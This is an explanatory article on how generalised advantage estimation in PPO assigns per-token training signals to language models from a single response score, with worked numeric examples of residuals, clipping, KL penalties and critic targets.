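# Generalised advantage estimation in PPO for language models, and why rewards for individual tokens are hard to obtain

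## How a language model is trained on one score per response

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows written instructions. Many later assistants and reasoning models were trained with variations of this method.

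Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is the step in PPO that gives each token its own training signal. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. GAE matters because this kind of training normally gives one reward for a whole response.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the prompt plus the tokens so far is the state (called the prefix from here on), and the next token is the action. The transition to the next state only appends the chosen token to the prefix. The episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

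The transition from one state to the next is simpler than in most of reinforcement learning. A robot that takes a step may slip, but appending a given token always has the same result. All the randomness therefore comes from the policy, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Episodes are also finite, so developers can set gamma, the discount on later rewards, to 1. A reward at the end then counts in full for the first token.

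The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token. Appending each token to the prefix doesn't involve the model's parameters, so that step contributes nothing to the gradient of the sum. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) works through this in detail. Training can therefore make a good response more likely only by making particular tokens more likely after particular prefixes.

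One can also treat the entire response as a single action. The InstructGPT paper describes its environment this way, as a "bandit" in which the model receives a prompt, produces a response and gets one reward before the episode ends. The training itself still uses PPO with a prediction at every token. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) suggests that this mismatch may be one reason for PPO's weaker results on language models, because PPO was designed for tasks with a reward at each step.

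### Where the score comes from

The outcome reward is the single score that a finished response receives. It has two common sources.

One is a reward model, a network that developers train on comparisons between whole responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI showed its labellers between four and nine responses to a prompt, asked for a ranking, and used every pair in the ranking as a comparison. To turn comparisons into scores, the recipe relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It takes the probability that a judge prefers response $y_c$ (chosen) to response $y_r$ (rejected) to be $\sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, where x is the prompt, r is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

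$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the implied probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Because this leaves the zero point undefined, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

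The network is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state into one number. The standard code, given in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reads that number at the last non-padding token of the response, normally the end-of-sequence token. The layer can also produce a number at any earlier token, but the loss doesn't use those numbers directly, so training doesn't define what they mean. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that they are almost always negative and treats only the number at the end as valid.

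The other source of the score is an automatic checker. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against unit tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and does not depend on human preferences. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training algorithms are the same for both sources.

"One score per response" needs a small qualification. When the score comes from a reward model, developers usually also charge the policy a penalty at each token for drifting from the model they started with:

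$$-\beta \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t = \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the policy, $\pi$, gives token $y_t$ after the prompt x and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives the same token the probability $q_t$, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Back to Basics* (2024) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) both describe giving the last token the reward model's score plus its own penalty, and every other token only its penalty. The penalty measures drift from the starting model and holds no information on whether the token made the response better. When a checker supplies the score, the policy has less to exploit, and Lambert observes in *Lecture 3* of his course on the subject that developers often shrink the penalty or remove it. The rest of this section leaves it out.

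### V, Q and the advantage

Three quantities describe how good a position or a choice is.

- The value of a prefix s, written V(s), is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from s.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected final reward if token a comes next and the current policy continues after that.
- The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better token a is than the policy's average choice at that prefix.

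The value V, the action value Q and the advantage all depend on the policy. A half-finished proof may have a high value for a policy that can complete it and a value near zero for one that cannot, and these values change as training changes the policy. Because the transition only appends a token, Q(s, a) equals the value of the longer prefix, V(s followed by a), whenever no reward arrives in between. Anyone who knew V exactly at every prefix could calculate each token's advantage by subtraction.

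A small example shows what the advantage is for. Suppose a policy is halfway through an algebra problem and must write either a plus or a minus sign. It gives plus a probability of 0.8 and minus 0.2. After a plus it goes on to reach the right answer half the time; after a minus, nine times in ten. A correct answer earns 1. Then

$$V = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

and the advantages are 0.5 − 0.58 = −0.08 for plus and 0.9 − 0.58 = +0.32 for minus. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities they cancel to zero, as advantages always do.

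Training should make the minus sign more likely. Policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, do this by sampling. They let the policy write, take the gradient of the log-probability of each token it wrote, and multiply that gradient by a weight saying how well things went:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $A_t$ is the advantage of token $a_t$ at prefix $s_t$. A positive weight pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down.

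Other weights give the same average. Let one parameter z control the choice, with the probability of minus equal to σ(z). The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.8 if the policy happened to write a minus and −0.2 if it wrote a plus, and the true slope of expected reward with respect to z is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.064. Four possible weights all recover that slope, with very different amounts of noise per sample:

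| Weight on the gradient | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward, R | 0.064 | 0.127 |
| Action value, Q | 0.064 | 0.108 |
| Final reward minus value, R − V | 0.064 | 0.029 |
| Advantage, Q − V | 0.064 | 0.009 |

If the raw reward is the weight, a plus sign that happens to lead to a correct answer pushes the policy towards plus, the worse choice, and a failed attempt produces no update. Weighting by the exact advantage moves z in the right direction on every sample, by 0.256 if the policy wrote a minus and by 0.016 if it wrote a plus.

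The quantity subtracted in the lower two rows is a baseline, which can be anything that does not depend on the token chosen. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1, so the gradients of their log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities, sum to zero. In the example, 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. V is the natural baseline, and it removes most of the noise here. The remaining noise, which is the difference between R − V and the exact advantage, comes from the tokens the policy samples after the sign.

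### PPO's clipped objective

Generating long responses is expensive, so developers want several gradient steps out of each batch. After the first step, however, the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with a ratio, $\rho_t$, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. The ratio starts at 1. Taken by itself it offers no protection against huge updates, so PPO clips it and maximises the average over tokens of

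$$\min(\rho_t A_t,\ c_t A_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the ratio clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε often set to 0.2. Clipping leaves a ratio inside the range unchanged and replaces one outside it with the nearer end.

The minus sign from the earlier example had a probability of 0.2 when the policy generated it, and its advantage is +0.32. If a few gradient steps raise the probability to 0.26, the ratio becomes 1.3. The unclipped term is then 1.3 × 0.32 = 0.416 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.32 = 0.384. PPO uses the smaller term, 0.384, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero and this token stops contributing to the update. If the probability had instead fallen to 0.14, the ratio would be 0.7 and the smaller term would be the unclipped one, 0.224, so the gradient would still raise the probability. For a negative advantage, the gradient is zero when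 the ratio is below 0.8, but it still lowers the probability when the ratio is above 1.2. Clipping does not strictly limit the ratio, because gradients from other tokens change the same parameters and can move the ratio past the boundary.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, and using no limit scored −0.39. The policies were tiny networks that moved joints, so the result may not carry over to language models. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) object in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that a limit on ratios treats tokens unevenly when the vocabulary is large. At ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before it reaches the limit, while one with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6. Clipping limits only how far a probability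 moves, and the advantage determines the direction. If the advantage has the wrong sign, PPO will move the probability in the wrong direction in small steps.

### The networks in a PPO run

A PPO run with a reward model uses four networks. The policy writes the responses and is the model the developers want to produce. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, used only to supply the probabilities in the drift penalty. The reward model, also frozen, scores finished responses; an automatic checker can replace it. The critic, or value network, predicts V for every prefix, and training updates it alongside the policy to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and targets computed from the rewards. The "old" policy in PPO's ratio is the policy as it was when it generated the batch, and the software can store its token probabilities instead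 of keeping a fifth network.

The critic often has the same architecture as the reward model and is often initialised from it, as in the InstructGPT recipe and *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. But the reward model scores a complete response, while the critic predicts from a partial response how it will turn out if this particular policy completes it. Shen and colleagues note that the critic must match the policy in capacity, which roughly doubles memory and compute.

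Some methods do not use a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. A leave-one-out baseline instead subtracts the mean reward of the other responses to the prompt, and also gives every token in a response the same advantage. According to Yang and colleagues, critic-free methods like these dominate current practice.

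### One number, thousands of tokens

The algebra example supplied the two success rates, 0.5 and 0.9, and the rest was arithmetic. In a real run, those rates are unknown. The policy writes a response, and a reward model or a checker returns one number. Estimating the success rate from any given prefix would require sampling many continuations from it. The responses can be very long. Qi and colleagues allow up to 24,000 tokens in one of their experiments on mathematics. In a response of that length with a pass-or-fail checker, the first 23,999 tokens earn a reward of zero and the last one earns 0 or 1. PPO's objective still requires a value of $A_t$ for every token, even though one early sign error may have settled the result and thousands of other tokens may have made no difference to it.

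## How GAE turns one score into a signal for every token

Once the policy has finished a response, generalised advantage estimation estimates the missing $A_t$ from the final reward and the critic's prediction of V at every prefix. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) used it in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* to train simulated robots to walk and to get up off the ground. They credit the formula to Kimura and Kobayashi (1998) and Wawrzyński (2009). Their own contribution was an analysis that covers a wider range of algorithms.

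### From one step to many

The temporal-difference residual, or TD residual, is the change in the critic's prediction when the policy adds a token, plus any reward that arrives with that token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here V is the critic's prediction, because the true value is unknown. When γ is 1 and a token receives no reward, the residual is the critic's prediction after the token minus its prediction before it. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the residual is −0.3.

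The residual is already an estimate of the advantage. If the critic is exact, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ equals Q, because appending a token has only one possible result. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ then gives the advantage, Q − V. If the critic is inexact, the estimate includes its errors at both prefixes.

One way to rely less on the critic is to wait. The policy writes k tokens, the software adds up whatever rewards arrive, and only then does it use a prediction. This gives the k-step estimates:

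$$\begin{aligned}
\hat A_t^{(1)} &= \delta_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) + r_t\\
\hat A_t^{(2)} &= \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} = \gamma^2 V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_t) + r_t + \gamma r_{t+1}\\
\hat A_t^{(k)} &= \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l\delta_{t+l} = \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) + \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l r_{t+l}
\end{aligned}$$

In the discounted sum of k TD errors, the intermediate value predictions cancel. The term $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ appears with a plus sign in $\delta_t$ and a minus sign in $\gamma\delta_{t+1}$, and the same happens at each later prefix except the last. A larger k uses more observed reward and relies less on the critic's later predictions, but it adds noise because the estimate includes the randomness of more sampled tokens.

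GAE does not pick one k. It averages all the estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1} \hat A_t^{(k)}$$

The factor 1 − λ makes the weights add up to 1. At λ = 0.5 they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

This average collapses into something much simpler. The residual $\delta_t$ appears in every estimate, $\delta_{t+1}$ in every estimate except the one-step one, and in general $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that looks more than l steps ahead. Its total weight, leaving γ aside, is therefore $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots)$, and this geometric series sums to $\lambda^l$. So

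$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The derivation assumes an endless episode, but responses end. If N tokens remain, counting the current one, all estimates of N steps or more are equal, since no further rewards or predictions exist. Their combined weight, $\lambda^{N-1}$, therefore goes to the N-step estimate. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses this finite form of the average (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer). The sum of residuals is the same, except that it stops at the last token.

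### Why later residuals matter

Schulman and colleagues also interpret the formula in terms of reward shaping, which makes the effect of λ easier to see. Reward shaping adds to each reward the change in some function of the state. If that function is the critic's V, with γ applied to the later prediction, the shaped reward at each step is δ. GAE is then the sum of future shaped rewards, discounted by γλ per step.

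If the critic were exact, the whole effect of a token would show up in its own residual. Later residuals would average to zero whatever the token was, so including them would only add noise. A real critic's predictions may reflect the effect late. For example, the critic might keep predicting 0.6 for forty tokens after a sign error and drop only when the equation stops working out. The later residuals then contain the delayed part of the effect, mixed with noise from the tokens in between, and λ sets how much of them GAE keeps. Residuals much more than 1/(1 − γλ) steps ahead hardly count. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, that scale is 20 tokens.

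The formula multiplies γ and λ together, but γ also appears inside δ, and the two parameters have different effects. A γ below 1 changes the quantity that GAE estimates, so it biases the gradient for the undiscounted reward even when the critic is perfect. A λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is wrong.

### The backward pass

Adding up all the future residuals separately for every token would waste a lot of work. Training code goes through the response once, from the last token to the first, and uses the recursion

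$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat A_{t+1}$$

with $\hat A_{T+1} = 0$ after the last token, T. Both NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the guide to one of the company's training libraries, and Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, give it in this form. In outline:

```
next_value = 0
running = 0
for t from T down to 1:
    delta = reward[t] + gamma * next_value - value[t]
    running = delta + gamma * lambda * running
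    advantage[t] = running
    next_value = value[t]
```

Most of the practical difficulty is in the bookkeeping around this loop. Responses in a batch differ in length, so the software pads the shorter ones. The reward has to go on the last token the policy generated, which is often not the last position in the array. Lambert lists a misplaced reward among the bugs that raise no error message, so the run continues and the policy learns the wrong thing. If developers pack several responses into one row, the code also has to reset `next_value` and `running` at each end-of-sequence token, or one response's advantages will affect another's. In multi-turn conversations, NVIDIA's library carries both numbers across separators unchanged.

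### Text with a single reward at the end

For language models, γ is usually set to 1, which is possible because episodes are finite. This also avoids penalising long responses relative to short ones, according to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025). However, Shen and colleagues report that several implementations keep γ just below 1 inside the recursion to reduce variance, while leaving the final reward undiscounted.

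With γ = 1, no drift penalty and a single reward R on the last token, the residuals become

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad \delta_T = R - V(s_T)$$

No reward can arrive after the end, so the value there is zero and the last residual contains no next prediction. The last residual is also the only one that contains the observed outcome, since all the others are differences between two outputs of the critic. The k-step estimates simplify in the same way. Each one that stops before the end equals $V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$, which is how *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) writes them.

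At λ = 0, each token's advantage is its own residual. For every token except the last, that residual is the change in the critic's value estimate, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, so the response's score directly affects only the last token's advantage.

At λ = 1, all the residuals count in full and the predictions between the current prefix and the end cancel:

$$\hat A_t = \big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) + \dots + \big(R - V(s_T)\big) = R - V(s_t)$$

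The critic is now only a baseline. R is the same for every token in the response, so any difference between the tokens' advantages comes from the critic. If the critic predicted the same value at every prefix, all the tokens would have equal advantages, as they do by design in GRPO.

When R is 0 or 1, V is the probability that the policy will get the answer right from this prefix. Developers sometimes rescale the reward. For example, NVIDIA's example configuration maps rewards of 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, so a prediction of 0 means a 50% chance of a right answer.

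### A response of four tokens

Suppose a response has four tokens, the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 at the prefixes before them, and the checker accepts the answer, so R = 1. The residuals are

- token 1: 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1
- token 2: 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3
- token 3: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
- token 4: 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

The backward pass at λ = 0.95 starts with 0.6 for token 4. Token 3 gets 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.67, token 2 gets −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.67 ≈ 0.34, and token 1 gets 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.34 ≈ 0.42. Repeating this for other settings gives:

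| Token | Prediction before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Token 2's advantage rises from −0.3 at λ = 0 to −0.1 at λ = 0.5, about +0.34 at λ = 0.95 and +0.4 at λ = 1. The response, the reward and the critic are the same in every column, yet PPO would make this token less likely at λ = 0.5 and more likely at λ = 0.95. The advantage changes sign at about λ = 0.63.

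Token 2's advantage changes with λ because λ sets the weights on its three k-step estimates. These estimates are −0.3 from the prediction one token later, −0.2 from the prediction two tokens later, and +0.4 from the actual outcome. At λ = 0.5, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives an advantage of −0.1. At λ = 0.95, the weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, so the advantage depends mostly on the outcome.

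With λ = 1, token 2 gets an advantage of +0.4 in this sample even if the critic is accurate and the token cut the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3. If the policy completed the response many times from the prefix after token 2, 30% of the completions would succeed and give an advantage of +0.4. The other 70% would have R = 0 and give −0.6. The average is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3, the same as the one-step advantage. With an accurate critic, λ = 0 gives −0.3 every time, while λ = 1 gives it only on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.46. A real batch rarely contains many completions of the same long prefix, so a chance success can raise the probability of a bad token in that update.

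The ranking within the response still reflects the critic's drop. At λ = 1, token 2 has the smallest advantage of the four, and it lies 0.3 below that of token 3. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, prove the general version: at λ = 1, the difference between the advantages of neighbouring tokens is always the critic's change in prediction across the earlier one. Below 1, the difference also depends on the later token's advantage:

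$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) - (1-\lambda)\hat A_{t+1}$$

### How the final reward fades with distance

Most tokens in a long response are far from the outcome, unlike those in a four-token response. The last residual, the only one that contains R, enters the advantage of token t with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. The following table shows how fast that weight falls as $T-t$ grows.

| λ | Tokens for the weight to halve | Weight 10 tokens before the last | 100 tokens before | 1,000 tokens before |
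|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The common default for λ is 0.95. Lambert gives this value for language models, and NVIDIA's configuration and *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) both use it. At that setting, 95% of the weight in a long response goes to estimates that extend at most 59 tokens ahead. For the opening of a response of several thousand tokens, the reward term is effectively zero, and the advantage is a weighted sum of nearby changes in the critic's output.

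Yuan and colleagues trace the default to older work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards build up along the way. In the 2015 robot experiments, the two-legged robot received a reward every hundredth of a second, based mostly on its forward speed, and learned best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Those settings correspond to a scale of roughly 20 to 70 steps, each with its own reward. By contrast, 20 tokens in the middle of a proof bring no reward from the checker.

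Outcomes can still affect early tokens through the critic, which learns from earlier batches. If the critic has learned that a certain kind of opening tends to fail, its prediction drops when the policy generates such an opening, and the drop enters the advantage at full weight however far away the end of the response is. A λ below 1 therefore makes training on early tokens depend on how well the critic has learned. To address this, some developers use separate values of λ for the policy and the critic, or raise λ for longer responses.

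Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Time Proximal Policy Optimization*, object to measuring distance in tokens. Many tokens, such as articles, are almost fully determined by what came before, while a few can redirect the whole argument. Yet a thousand predictable tokens shrink the reward's weight as much as a thousand decisive ones. They propose giving each prefix an information density between 0 and 1, based on how uncertain the policy is about the next token, and adding up these densities to measure distance. If the average density were 0.1, for example, 1,000 tokens would count as 100. A decay factor of 0.99 would then leave a weight of 0.37, compared with 0.00004 when counting tokens. This keeps some decay, but it assumes that uncertainty about the next token is a good measure of how much the token matters.

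### The penalty at every token

Training on preferences does give one reward at every token, a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Researchers call it the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The exact divergence at a prefix is an average over the whole vocabulary, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations often estimate it from the token the policy wrote, by subtracting the starting model's log-probability from the policy's. If this difference is $k_t$, each token receives a reward of $-\beta k_t$. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes this as a dense reward, in contrast to the reward model's sparse score on the last token. In a logged summary from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the end-of-sequence token has a score of 4.50, and the rest of the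 rewards are KL penalties.

The penalty enters GAE through the reward term in δ:

$$\delta_t = -\beta k_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad \delta_T = R - \beta k_T - V(s_T)$$

Suppose that in the four-token example β is 0.05, the policy gave token 2 a probability of 0.5, and the starting model gave it 0.1. Then $k_2 = \log 5 \approx 1.61$ and the penalty is about 0.08, which lowers the residual for token 2 from −0.30 to −0.38. At λ = 0.95, the advantage of token 2 falls from 0.34 to 0.26. The advantage of token 1 also falls, from 0.42 to 0.34, because it includes the residual for token 2. Tokens 3 and 4 keep their advantages, since the penalty came before them.

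The penalty $k_t$ is negative, and so acts as a small bonus, when the policy gives a token less probability than the starting model does. Its average over the policy's own choices is never negative, and it is zero at the beginning of training, when the policy and the starting model are the same network.

A token's penalty counts in full toward its advantage because it arrives at the same step, while the effect of the final reward fades with distance. If the last residual of 0.6 in the four-token example came a hundred tokens after token 2 instead, it would add only about 0.004 to token 2's advantage at λ = 0.95, but the penalty would still subtract 0.08. At that distance, information about quality has to come mostly from the critic.

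Penalties also add up with length. With β = 0.05, an average $k_t$ of 0.01 subtracts 0.5 from the total reward over 1,000 tokens, half the reward for a correct answer. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* warns that this could stop a model from learning to write long chains of reasoning. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.05 and settled on 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. NVIDIA's example for mathematics sets the penalty to zero. GRPO normally adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, which Lambert says avoids any interaction between the penalty and advantage estimation.

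### What the critic learns from

The critic's target for a prefix is the advantage that GAE has just computed plus the prediction the critic made when the policy generated the batch:

$$\hat G_t = \hat A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$$

Because the advantage is an estimate of the return minus $V_{\text{old}}$, adding $V_{\text{old}}$ back gives an estimate of the return itself. When a KL penalty is in use, this return is the final score minus the penalties still to come. In the four-token example without the penalty, the targets are:

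| Prefix before token | Old prediction | Target, λ = 0 | Target, λ = 0.5 | Target, λ = 0.95 | Target, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0, the critic's prediction for each prefix moves towards its prediction for the next one, so the final reward takes many updates to affect predictions early in the response. At λ = 1, the target for every prefix is the observed reward. Values in between mix the reward with the critic's later predictions, which is called bootstrapping, and the reward's weight in the target shrinks by the same factor $\lambda^{T-t}$ as in the advantage.

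Training minimises the squared error, averaged over the tokens in the batch:

$$L_V = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}_t \big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat G_t\big)^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. The code treats the targets as constants, so that gradients flow only through the new prediction.

Every prefix of a successful response gets the target 1, including the prefixes after a blunder. These targets still work on average because the critic is trained with squared error. If the policy succeeds from a prefix with probability p, the expected squared error of a prediction c is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is smallest at c = p. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the best prediction is the true value for the policy that generated the data. Their proof concerns the average over unlimited samples. In a real run, most long prefixes occur only once, each with a single target of 0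 or 1, so the critic has to estimate the probability from similar prefixes. That probability also changes as the policy changes.

Implementations differ on which λ to use for the targets. Schulman and colleagues used the full observed return (λ = 1) for their robots, but also tried matching the λ of their advantages and noticed no difference in performance. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* also uses the observed return for the critic, while keeping λ = 0.95 for the advantages. Yuan and colleagues argue that the choice matters more for long text. Any λ below 1, they say, removes the reward from the targets of early prefixes and puts the critic's own predictions into its targets, which tends to make training unstable.

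Many implementations also clip the critic's loss, much as PPO clips the policy's:

$$L_V = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}_t \max\Big(\big(V_\phi - \hat G_t\big)^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V_\phi,\, V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon_v,\, V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon_v) - \hat G_t\big)^2\Big)$$

Suppose the prefix before token 4 has an old prediction of 0.4 and a target of 1, with $\varepsilon_v$ = 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 0.6, the clipped error stays at (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and is larger than the unclipped error, so this prefix stops contributing to the gradient. The critic may therefore need several batches to correct a large error. NVIDIA's library leaves this clipping off by default, but the example configuration turns it on with a range of 0.2.

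### One iteration of PPO

An iteration with a reward model runs roughly as follows.

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the software stores the log-probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The reference model computes its own log-probabilities for the same tokens, which gives the KL penalties.
4. The critic predicts V at every prefix, and the software stores these predictions as $V_{\text{old}}$.
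5. The backward pass computes the residuals and the advantages. Adding $V_{\text{old}}$ gives the critic's targets.
6. The software usually normalises the advantages across the batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
7. The policy and the critic take gradient steps on smaller portions of the batch, typically going through the whole batch two to six times by Lambert's figures.
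8. The updated policy generates the next batch.

The normalisation in step 6 keeps the size of the updates steady, but it can change the sign of an advantage. If a batch consisted only of the four-token response, the mean advantage at λ = 1 would be 0.55, and subtracting it would move token 2 from +0.40 to −0.15 before the division. Real batches contain many responses, so the mean usually depends little on any one of them, but subtracting it can still change the sign of advantages near zero.

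The advantages and targets stay fixed throughout step 7. Only the policy's probabilities and the critic's predictions change from one gradient step to the next.

The order of steps 5 and 7 matters. Schulman and colleagues computed advantages with the critic from before the update, and warned that updating it first would add bias. In the extreme case, a critic that had memorised the batch would predict R at every prefix of each response, so every residual would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. NVIDIA's library trains the critic before the policy in each iteration, but this is safe because the advantages have already been computed from the stored predictions.

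## When the estimated difference between Q and V is accurate enough in theory

PPO trains on an estimate of Q minus V, and the critic supplies one or both terms. No critic is exact, but its errors matter only if they change the gradient. This doesn't depend on size alone, since a large error can leave the gradient unchanged while a small one can reverse it.

### Q and V from the same network

Appending a token has only one possible result, so with γ = 1 the action value is exactly the reward plus the true value of the next prefix:

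$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1})$$

If the values are exact, the one-step residual therefore equals the token's advantage in every sample, whereas for a robot it equals the action's advantage only on average. With a learned critic, all the error in the language model's one-step residual comes from the critic's value estimates.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, train agents that run commands in a sandbox and read the output. If a command's output can vary, the prefix after it depends on chance, so the equation holds only on average at that step.

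Schulman and colleagues considered training a network to predict Q directly but decided against it for two reasons. V is easier to learn because it takes only the state as input, and a learned Q would have limited them to the kind of estimate that relies most on the network. For text, a separate Q network would also be redundant, because the Q of a token is already V at the prefix that ends with that token.

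*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true advantages also have a fixed total, R − V(s₁), which is the outcome minus the chance of success before the first token. Token-level training divides this total among the tokens. But a correct total is no evidence of a good critic, because the intermediate predictions cancel out whatever their values. In the four-token example, the residuals would still add up to 0.5 if the three later predictions were random numbers.

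### Estimators that leave the gradient unbiased

Schulman and colleagues call an estimator γ-just ("gamma-just") if it can replace the true advantage without changing the expected gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\gamma}(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

Here $A^\gamma$ is the advantage for rewards discounted by γ, and it equals the ordinary advantage when γ = 1. Because the condition applies to the average of a product, an estimate can differ from the advantage at every token and still be γ-just.

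Their Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition. Suppose the estimator has the form

$$\hat A_t = \hat Q_t - b_t$$

where $\hat Q_t$ may use anything that happens from step t onwards, provided that its average equals $Q(s_t, a_t)$ for every prefix and token, and $b_t$ uses only what came before $a_t$. Then the estimator is γ-just. The proof treats the two parts separately. Averaging over everything after $a_t$ turns $\hat Q_t$ into Q. The $b_t$ part is a baseline, so it contributes nothing on average.

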